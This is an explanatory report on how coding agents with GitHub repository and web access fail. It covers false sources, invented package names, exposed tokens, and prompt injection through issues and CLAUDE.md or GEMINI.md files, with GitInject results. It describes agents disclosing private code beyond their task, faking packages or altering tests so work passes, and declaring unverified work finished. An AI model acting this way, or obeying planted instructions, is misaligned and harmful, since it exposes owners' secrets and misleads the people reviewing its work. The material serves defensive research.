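# Limits on coding agents with repository and internet access: unreliable sources, exposed tokens and comment spam

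## What a repository-connected coding agent can read, hold and write

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands and changing code, without a person directing each step. Many agents now sort bug reports, update documentation and propose fixes in software projects. *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account by GitHub, which hosts many of the world's software projects, describes the security design of the company's own agent product. It opens with three questions about agents that have access to both a project and the internet. GitHub asks whether the owner will end up wondering if the agent relied on documentation from "a sketchy website", whether the agent will publish a code change with an access token inside it, and what happens if it decides one day to "add noisy comments to every open issue".

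A coding agent with repository and internet access can rely on bad information, expose a secret such as an access token, or post too many public comments. All three are possible because the agent chooses its own steps and can read what strangers write, access secrets and publish text, usually with nobody watching.

### Repositories, issues and the events that start an agent

GitHub's *About repositories* defines a repository as a place to store a software project's code, its files and each file's revision history. A repository can be public or private. People can file reports or requests about the project, called issues, and others reply in comments. GitHub's guide to communicating on the site gives an example from the company's own documentation project, in which a user opened an issue suggesting a different background colour for a banner on the Chinese pages because the blue made its text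 unreadable. Once a discussion has settled on a fix, a contributor can create a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review. If the maintainers (the people responsible for the project) accept the change, they merge it into the main code.

Projects on GitHub can automate much of their routine work with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows. An event in the repository can start a workflow, and GitHub's introduction to Actions lists triggers such as a new issue, a new pull request or a newly pushed change. A workflow can also run on a schedule or at the request of other software. When somebody opens an issue, one example workflow in GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* gives it the label "triage", meaning that the issue still needs sorting.

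That workflow does the same thing every time. If a maintainer replaces the labelling step with a coding agent and leaves the trigger alone, every new issue starts a model that reads the issue and decides what to do about it. A stranger can start a run at any hour by filing an issue, and that issue is the first text the agent reads. The maintainer sees the result later, if at all.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows and how widely people use agents

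GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's open-source tool for running coding agents inside Actions. A maintainer describes the task in ordinary language in a text file, under a header that sets when the agent runs, which tools it has and what it may change. The tool then compiles the file into a normal Actions workflow. Older automation follows rules such as "if issue has label X, do Y", according to GitHub's *Glossary* for the product. An agentic workflow can be asked to "analyze this issue and provide helpful context", and the model works out what would be helpful. The model can come from GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, among others. In its FAQ, GitHub still recommends conventional workflows for builds, tests and deployments, where the same input should always give the same result.

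GitHub Next, the company's research group, started the tool with Microsoft Research and Azure Core Upstream. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the technical preview to February 2026, a month before GitHub published its three questions. The public preview followed on 11 June, and in its announcement GitHub (2026) quoted executives at the car retailer Carvana and at Marks & Spencer as satisfied users. The tool became generally available on 28 October 2026 for every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan. GitHub has disclosed no adoption figures since then, according to Rojas, so how many projects run an unattended agent this way is unknown.

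Better figures exist for coding agents in general. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total. In March, agents drafted about a sixth as many, and their share was 17%. These figures imply that pull requests of all kinds more than doubled in six months, leaving many more to review or skip. The published share does not separate agents working alone from agents that a developer was steering. EconoTimes cautions that it also does not measure the quality of the code.

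### Why every program on a runner can see the tokens

A workflow runs on a temporary machine called a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub supplies. Each workflow has one or more jobs, each job is made up of steps, and all the steps in a job run on the same runner. A step can therefore use what an earlier step produced. For example, one step can build the program and the next can test it.

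Steps often need a token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on an account or service. A token has a scope, meaning the things it permits, and a lifetime. Actions automatically creates a job token for each job. According to GitHub's documentation, this token's permissions are limited to the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own runners is after six hours at most. A coding agent usually also needs a model key, a secret that identifies which account to bill, because the model runs on a provider's servers.

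By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job runs in a single trust domain, so all programs on the runner have the same level of trust. Tokens and keys are stored in configuration files and in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. According to GitHub, all processes on the virtual machine can see these tokens and keys. A spell checker can therefore read the key to a paid model service, even though it doesn't need it.

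This design is reasonable for conventional automation, and GitHub calls it a feature. A maintainer chose every step in advance, the steps behave the same way on each run, and sharing makes them fast and easy to combine. An agent is less predictable because it chooses its commands during the run, after reading whatever the issue and the web contain. If it can run shell commands, it can search configuration files, login keys and old logs for credentials, then send them to a website or post them in a public comment. Whether it can do so in a given project depends on whether the operator has isolated the tokens from it, for example by keeping them in a separate container.

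Actions has some protections, but they give limited help here. It blanks out secrets that a program prints to the log, but GitHub's *Compromised runners* states that this "is not a true security boundary", since a program can put a secret in the log on purpose. Actions also restricts pull requests from a fork, which is somebody else's copy of the repository. The ordinary workflow that such a pull request starts has read-only permissions and no access to secrets. Workflows started by issues and comments do not get the same restrictions, although these also come from strangers. That difference was easier to defend for conventional workflows, which could do damage by running proposed code but had little reason to act on the text of a bug report. It is harder to defend for an agent whose job is to act on that text.

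### A triage agent on a public project

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A developer maintains a popular public library and also has several private repositories, some containing unpublished client work. Issues arrive faster than the developer can sort them, so the developer installs a coding agent directly in an ordinary Actions workflow, without the extra protections of GitHub Agentic Workflows. Each new issue triggers the agent, which investigates and replies to the reporter.

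| | What the triage agent has | Why the owner provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Issues and comments, from anyone with an account | Bug reports come from strangers |
| Reads | The project's code and documentation | To check whether a reported bug is real |
| Reads | Web search results and the pages behind them | Error messages often have published explanations |
| Holds | A read token that covers all the owner's repositories | Some related code lives outside the public project |
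| Holds | A model key | Every call to the model needs it |
| Writes | Comments on the project's issues, through the job token | To answer the reporter |

None of these choices is outlandish, but the read token carries some risk. The job token cannot open the owner's other repositories, so a workflow that needs them requires a broader credential, typically a personal access token that the owner creates by hand. GitHub ranks personal tokens near the bottom of its recommended methods. The older "classic" kind gives access to all of a person's own repositories and to those of the organisations they can reach. The owner in the example has at least made the token read-only. It exposes almost nothing on the public project, since anybody can read that code anyway, so the danger is almost entirely to the private repositories.

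The agent's permission to comment is also broader than its task. It needs to answer only one issue per run, but the job token lets it write on any issue in the repository, so the token does not prevent it from commenting on every open one. One built-in limit is that actions a workflow takes with the job token do not start further workflow runs, with two exceptions for deliberate dispatch requests. This prevents automation from repeatedly triggering itself, but it does not apply if the owner uses a separately created token. GitHub shows a labelling workflow with each kind of token, and the new label can start other workflows only in the version with the separately created one.

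A web tool that the owner added for reading can also send information out of the runner, because search queries and page requests carry text with them.

Moving the agent to GitHub Agentic Workflows would change several rows of the table. There the agent starts with read-only permissions and no access to the repository's secrets. It posts through staged writes, in which the agent requests a change and separate software checks it and carries it out. An owner can change these defaults, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a workflow's author adds. On public repositories, the tool also hides from the agent any text not written by owners, members or collaborators, but a triage agent is useless if it cannot see strangers' bug reports. GitHub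 therefore tells people writing triage workflows to let all users' content through, so a triage agent necessarily reads untrusted text.

A sample cost display on GitHub's home page for the tool lists six runs of an issue-triage workflow. Five took two to four minutes and 9 to 15 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. The other ran for 44 turns and nearly ten minutes before a spending cap stopped it at about a dollar. At that price, an owner can afford to run the agent on every issue but is unlikely to watch each run.

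### Mistakes, manipulation and agents that exceed their task

The triage agent's simplest failures are accidents. It might search for an error message, find a page about an older version of the library and tell the reporter to change a setting that no longer exists. It might paste diagnostic output that contains the model key into its reply. If an instruction is badly worded, the agent could answer every open issue when the owner meant only the new one. A successful run is weak evidence that the next one will go well, because the same agent can take different steps on similar input.

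An outsider can also cause the same results deliberately, usually through prompt injection. This is text in material the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction, though its operator never gave it. Anyone who can open an issue can try to make the triage agent recommend a false page, reveal a key or fill the project with comments this way, without an account on the runner or a stolen password.

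An agent can also exceed its task without an outsider planting an instruction. Suppose a reporter describes a bug whose cause is not visible in the public code. The agent notices that its read token also opens a private repository with a related component, finds the cause there, and quotes the relevant lines in its public answer. The answer may well be correct, but the agent has disclosed the owner's private code by taking a step that helped with the task and that nobody had authorised. GitHub, which builds and runs such agents, describes them as "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and says they have many tricks for doing so, but it does not report how often this behaviour occurs.

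It can be hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or exceeded its task. If the owner only told the agent to help the reporter, it may be impossible to say whether it misread its permission or went past it. Manipulation can be just as hard to recognise afterwards, since a false page may mislead an agent whether its author was hostile or the page was merely out of date.

The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, and a filter on incoming text may stop some outsiders, but neither does much about an agent that oversteps on its own. GitHub's threat model leaves the cause open and assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. A restriction designed on that assumption, such as a token that cannot open private repositories, works the same way whatever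 the cause. It does much less against bad information, because the triage agent can repeat a false claim from a web page in a single polite comment without exceeding its permissions.

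## Web sources that give a coding agent false information

An unreliable source contains claims that are wrong, outdated or planted. For example, an old page might lead the triage agent to recommend a setting that no longer exists. Prompt injection gives the agent instructions, but a page like this misleads it only through false claims, so software that scans incoming text for instructions won't flag it.

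The definition doesn't depend on motive, because a stale claim and a planted one can have the same wording and lead an agent to write the same code. But motive affects how often an agent encounters the claim, since someone who plants a false page will also try to make it easy to find.

### Outdated documentation and wrong explanations

A coding agent can copy an error from a web page into committed code. The agent searches, opens a page about an older release and copies the function call it finds there. If the function no longer exists, the program fails when that line runs, and the agent will probably look again. If the function still exists but its default behaviour has changed, the program runs and the agent opens a pull request. The maintainer then sees plausible code that matches a real documentation page.

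The clearest measurements concern version numbers. Install instructions often name an exact release, and a release with no known vulnerability when the page was written may have one by the time an agent reads it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine pairings of a model with a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and decides which need approval. The harnesses were Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor. Each agent had to set up a project using the files in it. In one scenario, the file listing the required packages specified an old release with a known vulnerability. Each pairing was tested three times on each of ten popular packages, and all 270 runs installed the vulnerable release.

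Claude Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package. It did so in 28 of 30 runs through Claude Code and 15 of 30 through Copilot CLI. In the other seven pairings of model and tool, the agent never mentioned the vulnerability. The models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly, so ignorance was not the problem. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused one such package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

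A similar problem appears in committed code. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes (changes to the outside packages a project uses). In that study, agents chose known-vulnerable versions in their pull requests 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The gap is modest, and people also copy old version numbers.

A vendor's own documentation can also become unreliable. Some websites publish an llms.txt file, a summary of their pages for language models to read. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious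 code* lists renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and hallucinated documentation among the possible reasons. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of the programs that started the installs showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

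Wrong explanations are harder to measure than wrong version numbers. The closest test of how agents handle misleading forum answers is in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which inserted plausible but incorrect diagnoses of GitHub issues into the work of coding agents. Some agents rechecked the code and rejected the diagnosis, but others accepted it without question. One repeated the claim that a program mishandled a certain type of data, although it had already viewed the code that handled that type correctly.

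### Machine-written pages and manipulated search

Software writes much of what agents read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that a plugin had produced two thirds of the 584,107 llms.txt files it examined. A generated file can be accurate, but perhaps no person has read it through.

Copying can multiply errors in such material. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that an invented package called "react-codeshift" spread to 237 repositories in January 2026. It spread through machine-written skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. An agent that then checked the name by searching public code would have found hundreds of apparent uses, all copied from one mistake.

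An attacker can deliberately cause the same effect by influencing search results. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examined how coding assistants install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. The assistant either installed a skill under a name it had produced itself or searched for that name and installed the top-ranked result. The study had also allowed for the assistant showing the user the results and letting them choose, but this was never observed. An attacker therefore only needs to rank first for a name that the model is likely to guess.

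Code generators that search a collection of documents before answering have a related weakness. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a single planted example made about 48% of the output of CodeLlama, an older open model, vulnerable under one search method, though some of that code would presumably have been insecure anyway. The result is awkward for reviewers because the output did not look worse. For another model, similarity to the correct answer rose from 0.76 to 0.78 as the number of planted examples increased from zero to nine.

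*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) shows how an attacker can build such an example. The attacker starts with genuine code and keeps its function, names and documentation where possible, so that it still matches the same searches. The attacker then adds a weakness and comments claiming that the code is secure. These comments can mislead an agent that relies on them to judge whether the code is safe.

These experiments put the false example in a collection that the attacker could already write to. They measure the damage once a bad example ranks highly, but provide little evidence about how hard it is to make one rank highly on the public web.

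### Package names that models invent

A model can also supply the false information itself. Most programs rely on packages, which installers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can then register the missing name and upload harmful code under it, which is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already documented the attack in 2023.

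*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study that later work builds on. The researchers gave programming questions to 16 models, generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and compared the recommended packages with the registries' full lists. The full USENIX Security paper, *We Have a Package for You!*, reports that invented packages averaged at least 5.2% of recommendations for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

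These errors are useful to an attacker because they recur. When the researchers repeated the same question, about 45% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can ask a model likely questions, collect the names that recur and register them.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, which is about the same rate as the better commercial models in 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial models. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products.

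Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, but a recheck against the live registries lowered every model's figure by about a fifth. Part of the difference arose because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the import statement, and the earlier method had counted some correct import names as inventions. Older figures that do not allow for this may be somewhat too high.

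Within roughly six months, someone had registered about 1% of the names (25 of 2,282). Churilov did not infer intent, since defenders reserve names too, but at least one of the new packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

All of these rates describe models answering from memory, and an agent with tools can do better. Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models on a project that used the Celery package without naming it in its documentation, and all seven worked out the correct name in every run. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* also found that coding agents with validation steps invent fewer packages, though they still invent some. Agents may do worse with skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found models repeating some invented skill names up to 78% of the time. The researchers published a harmless skill under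 one such name and asked Claude Code the original question again, and it recommended that skill.

An invented package name reaches committed code when the agent adds it to the project's list of required packages. If nobody has registered the name, the next installation fails and somebody notices. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds, and everyone who later sets up the project downloads the attacker's code. The package also has a page in the registry. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a convincing description, documentation and a repository, so even a developer who looks the package up may be reassured.

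### When a false claim is also an install command

A project page might give an install command that fetches a harmful package. Such a page could count as an unreliable source, because it misstates what the project needs, or as prompt injection, because it contains a command to execute.

One way to tell an unreliable source from a planted instruction is to assume that the text's claims are true and check whether the action it asks for falls within the task. If the package were genuine, running the command would be part of the setup that the owner requested, so the fault lies in the claim and the page is an unreliable source. If the text asks for something outside the task even if all its claims are true, such as sending a private file to a stranger, it is a planted instruction. The test is less precise when the task is vague. An owner who told the triage agent to "investigate" bugs may never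 have considered whether that includes installing packages to reproduce them.

Bagmar and Saraf's main experiment mostly tests false claims, because they asked the agents to read the project files and install everything. Nearly every pairing caught obvious misspellings of package names, but the pairings caught false sources much less often. When the project's README (its introductory page) added an untrusted package server at a local address, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught it in all ten runs, while the other eight pairings caught it in three runs at most. A local address can be a developer's own copy of the registry, so those misses are more forgivable. When the server had an outside address, three pairings caught it every time and six never did.

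Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. On the same project, Opus 4.8 detected the local server in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Code pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to warning signs. Sonnet 4.6's detection of the outside address rose from 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code to 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI, whose built-in guidance emphasizes security more.

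In a test described in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) wrote false guides to two payment and banking services, each requiring a package that did not exist, and served them to Claude models through Context Hub, a tool that supplies agents with community-written documentation. Haiku, the smallest model, added the fake package in all 80 runs and never warned about it. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs, sometimes after warning that it looked suspicious, and Opus never added it.

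The guides also told the agent to edit CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance for later agents, to require the fake package. Opus did this in 15 of the 40 runs on one guide and in none on the other. That edit is closer to a planted instruction, since the owner had asked for a working integration, not new project rules. Shmueli develops a competing product. The test also told the models to follow the documentation's setup steps, which probably raised the rates.

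### Checks to make before using a source

Going to official sources first is sensible because it would rule out many bad tutorials, but it doesn't help when the official source is at fault, as on the 120 company sites, or when the false claim is in the project's own README.

Pinning a package to an exact version stops an installer from silently choosing another. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, an untrusted server offered a testing package as version 99.0.0, and the installer picked it because it takes the highest version available. An exact pin would have excluded it. Adding a hash, a fingerprint of the expected file, would also exclude a different file with the right version number. But a pin keeps the version originally chosen even if it is vulnerable, and the 270 vulnerable installations all came from pins.

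Looking up a package name in the registry helps catch names the model invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieving package information before answering cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% on average, across models that included some very small ones. The lookup doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspect names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Requiring packages to be a minimum age would hold back newly registered ones, but an attacker can wait until the package is old enough.

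Asking the agent to be careful works only for the danger mentioned in the request. When Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific warnings about package sources, detection of a hidden package server rose from 0% to 93%, but detection of an old vulnerable version stayed at 0%. Asking the agent to review a package after installing it is too late, because the package's code has already run. Sonnet found the malicious package in all ten reviews that followed an installation.

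Bagmar and Saraf therefore wrote a check that runs outside the model, just before installation. It examines the package's name, age and source, and looks up the version in a vulnerability database. It stopped ten of the eleven attacks they tried, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. They had built it with those attacks in mind, so it would probably stop a smaller share of others. It also covers only one install command, so installing a package another way bypasses it.

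Advice is harder to check than a package because there is often nothing to look up. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a screen that checks security guidance before it reaches a coding assistant. When the planted advice was openly unsafe, the screen achieved an F1 score of 92.3%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Detecting subtly weakened advice required outside knowledge that the screen lacked.

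### What tests catch and miss

Coding agents most naturally check information by running the project's tests. This works well on some kinds of false information and hardly at all on others.

| False information | What the tests are likely to show | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A function that the installed version lacks | An error, if a test reaches that line | Documentation for the installed version |
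| A package that nobody has registered | A failed installation | A registry lookup |
| An invented name that an attacker has registered | Nothing, if the package does what the code expects | Package age, or a list of approved packages |
| An old release with a known vulnerability | Nothing, if the release still works | A vulnerability database |
| Example code with a security weakness | Nothing, unless a test targets that weakness | Security tests or expert review |

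Harmful packages can run code during installation, before any tests start. Code based on insecure examples can pass functional tests because a program can work without a safety check. For this reason, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) used both security and functional tests after planting guidance that presented removing such checks as ordinary engineering practice. Standard code scanners may not help much either. *ImportSnare* (2025) ran three of them on code that models wrote using hijacked manuals and found no significant difference from code written using clean manuals, partly because the models' ordinary output already contained so many faults.

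An agent that believes a false page may also write its tests from that page, and the code will then pass the tests despite the error. Agents can also defeat tests more directly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) used projects that needed a package the agent could not obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute package or altered the tests, so the right response was to report failure.

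In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how far agents' own testing can be trusted. The agents were given no false documentation, so the mistakes were their own. Ten agents, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when hidden tests showed a mistake. After such a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When models judged whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

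One external message that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But the message came from hidden tests of the code's behavior, and such tests would not have caught Bagmar and Saraf's ten vulnerable releases, all of which installed and loaded cleanly. A triage agent that only answers questions has even less protection, because its advice isn't tested until the reporter tries it.

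## Instructions planted in text the agent reads

Prompt injection works because the model receives strangers' text together with the owner's instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart. The injected text doesn't need to contain a false claim.

### How a stranger's text reaches the model

In the triage example, when someone reports a bug, GitHub gives the workflow an event record that includes the issue's title and body. In the workflow file, the owner has written a prompt asking the agent to investigate the report and reply to its author, with placeholders for the title and body. GitHub Actions replaces the placeholders with whatever the reporter typed, so the owner's instructions and a stranger's text become one string.

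The harness adds some general instructions and a description of the tools, then sends everything to the model as a single sequence of text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page, adds its text to the end of the sequence and calls the model again. Comments, files and search results enter the same way. By the tenth turn, the sequence may contain two sentences from the owner and several thousand words from strangers.

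Providers label which parts of this sequence came from the operator and which came from a tool, and training teaches models to give the operator priority. But the labels are also input that the model has to interpret, and its tendency to follow them is learned and can fail. In the triage example, the labels don't separate the owner from the reporter, because the placeholder put the report inside the owner's message.

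### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases, and many early websites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor could type SQL into a name field and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

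In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous. The comparison can tempt people to look for the same cure for both.

The comparison is partly sound. In both cases, a program combines its own instructions with a stranger's text, the system that receives the result may act on that text, and the harm depends on what the system has permission to do.

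The comparison with SQL injection fails because databases and language models process input differently. A database executes commands and stores or compares values, so a parameterised query only has to preserve a distinction that the database already makes. A language model only predicts the text that comes next and makes no such distinction, so a fix has no existing boundary to enforce. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to favour the operator, putting markers around outside text or scanning for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Blocking known phrases is a particularly weak defence, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

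The database fix also relies on the visitor's text, such as a surname typed into a form, never being a legitimate command. But an issue is often a request, and the owner installed the triage agent to act on requests. Even if every sentence written by a stranger were perfectly marked, the agent would still have to decide whether the request falls within its task, and a vague prompt may leave that unclear.

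David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for language models David C advises limiting what a successful attack can do, and not using a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the triage agent would not have the token for the private repositories in any run that a stranger's issue starts.

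In August 2025 Schneier wrote of prompt injection, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The same article contains the best evidence for optimism. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. A model without a built-in boundary could still resist almost every attack in practice, but whether it does has to be measured.

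A workflow can also partly reproduce the protection of a parameterised query by separating the model from the commands. For example, the workflow may accept only a label from a fixed list, which ordinary software then applies. Planted text can then cause a wrong label and little else. This works for sorting issues, but not for an agent that investigates bugs and writes free-form answers, because those answers can't be limited to a fixed list.

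### Exposed workflows on GitHub

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for projects in which a stranger's text could take this route. They describe two patterns, and a workflow in OpenAI's public Codex repository contained both. When somebody opened an issue, the workflow put the issue's title and body into a prompt that asked the agent to choose labels. One setting let any GitHub user trigger the workflow.

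The researchers call this pattern prompt-to-agent injection, because the planted text reaches an agent that has tools. A later job in the same workflow used the agent's answer in a command that changed the issue's labels. This is prompt-to-script injection, in which ordinary software acts on what the model wrote, and it can happen even if the model has no tools. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

To find other cases, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces text from an issue, comment or pull request into a prompt, and from the model's answer into later commands. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, outside text had a route to an agent or to a sensitive command, but in 362 of these a check on who could start the run blocked it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable. They also checked 400 alerts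 that only other scanners had raised and found 13 genuine cases that their program had missed.

The attack route began with an issue's title or body in 429 of the 496 confirmed cases. In 391 cases, an attacker could cause a change on GitHub, such as a new comment or label, and in 307 an attacker could reach a shell or another tool.

The confirmed cases make up 3.7% of the workflows, but most of them do not involve a coding agent in the strict sense. Only 103 show the prompt-to-agent pattern. A single component, ai-inference, which sends text to a model and returns the answer, accounts for 393. The danger in those cases comes from what the workflow does with the answer. Seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers responded to the researchers are named summary.yml, so some of the ai-inference cases may come from people copying a template.

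About half of the 795 workflows that used the ai-inference component were exploitable, compared with 13 of the 5,212 that used Anthropic's Claude Code component. Anthropic's component can restrict who starts the agent, and ai-inference has no such control. Of the 881 workflows with a route for outside text, 335 had an effective check from the component, while only 56 had one written by the project owner. Safe defaults would therefore probably protect more projects than advice to owners would.

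Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on telling the model to ignore injection attempts. Wang and colleagues did not count this as a defense, because the warning is in the same text as the attack and the same model interprets both. They suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the issue's text out of the owner's message, though the model still receives it as input.

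Repairs have been slow. Other people had already reported 153 of the confirmed cases, but these remained open. The other 343 were new, and the researchers prioritized 187 in repositories that looked active. The repositories for 102 of those had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. By the time of writing, maintainers had responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24.

"Confirmed" here means a stranger's text could reach the agent or a later command without an effective check. The researchers did not attack the live projects, so the 496 cases do not measure how often a given model would follow planted instructions.

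### Live attacks on four providers' agents

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey planted instructions. Their software creates a temporary repository, runs a real workflow in it, submits the attack and inspects the result. They ran eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding agent Cline. Some attacks were meant to steal a token or key, others to get a bad change past the agent's review, and one to run up the owner's model bill. No person approved the runs beforehand.

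Attackers planted instructions mainly in the text of issues and pull requests or in configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, the file of standing guidance that Shmueli's false documentation told agents to edit. Codex uses AGENTS.md for the same purpose, and Gemini uses GEMINI.md. When somebody proposes a code change, the workflow copies the proposed files onto the runner for the agent to review. If these include a guidance file, the harness loads it as the project's own instructions before the review starts, even if the maintainers never merge the change.

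| Model | Attacks that worked from issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
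| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In total, 4 of 30 attacks planted in ordinary text succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 planted in a configuration file. The table omits the attack that runs up the model bill, which succeeded against all four providers' agents.

Configuration mattered as much as the model. Isbarov and colleagues put the same instruction to reveal Gemini's model key in the pull request text and in GEMINI.md. It failed in all five runs from the pull request text, with each of three Gemini models, and succeeded in all five from GEMINI.md. The theft also depended on the workflow's trigger. GitHub usually withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, but the researchers had switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that lifts this restriction. Owners who want automatic review of outside contributions have a reason to do the same.

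The platform could change the result too. An instruction in the pull request text to reveal a token failed in every run with Claude Code on GitHub and GitLab, but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that Hugging Face's agent does not separate such text from the operator's instructions, but they didn't confirm this.

The model still mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, although Anthropic's component tells Claude to always follow CLAUDE.md.

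One of those attacks required no token or shell command. The attacker proposed a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a guidance file that put that type of flaw outside the reviewer's scope. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it in a comparison run without the file. Restricting an agent's tools does little against this attack, because the harm comes from an omission in the review.

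Many other attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the model. The researchers tested 69 possible attack channels in real runs and compared the results with the predictions of three simulators from earlier research. Of these channels, 55 failed, often because of a sandbox or a network restriction. The best simulator wrongly predicted that 10 of the 14 working channels would fail, and the other two wrongly predicted that all 14 would. The simulators' imitation runners did not contain the files and settings that the attacks exploited.

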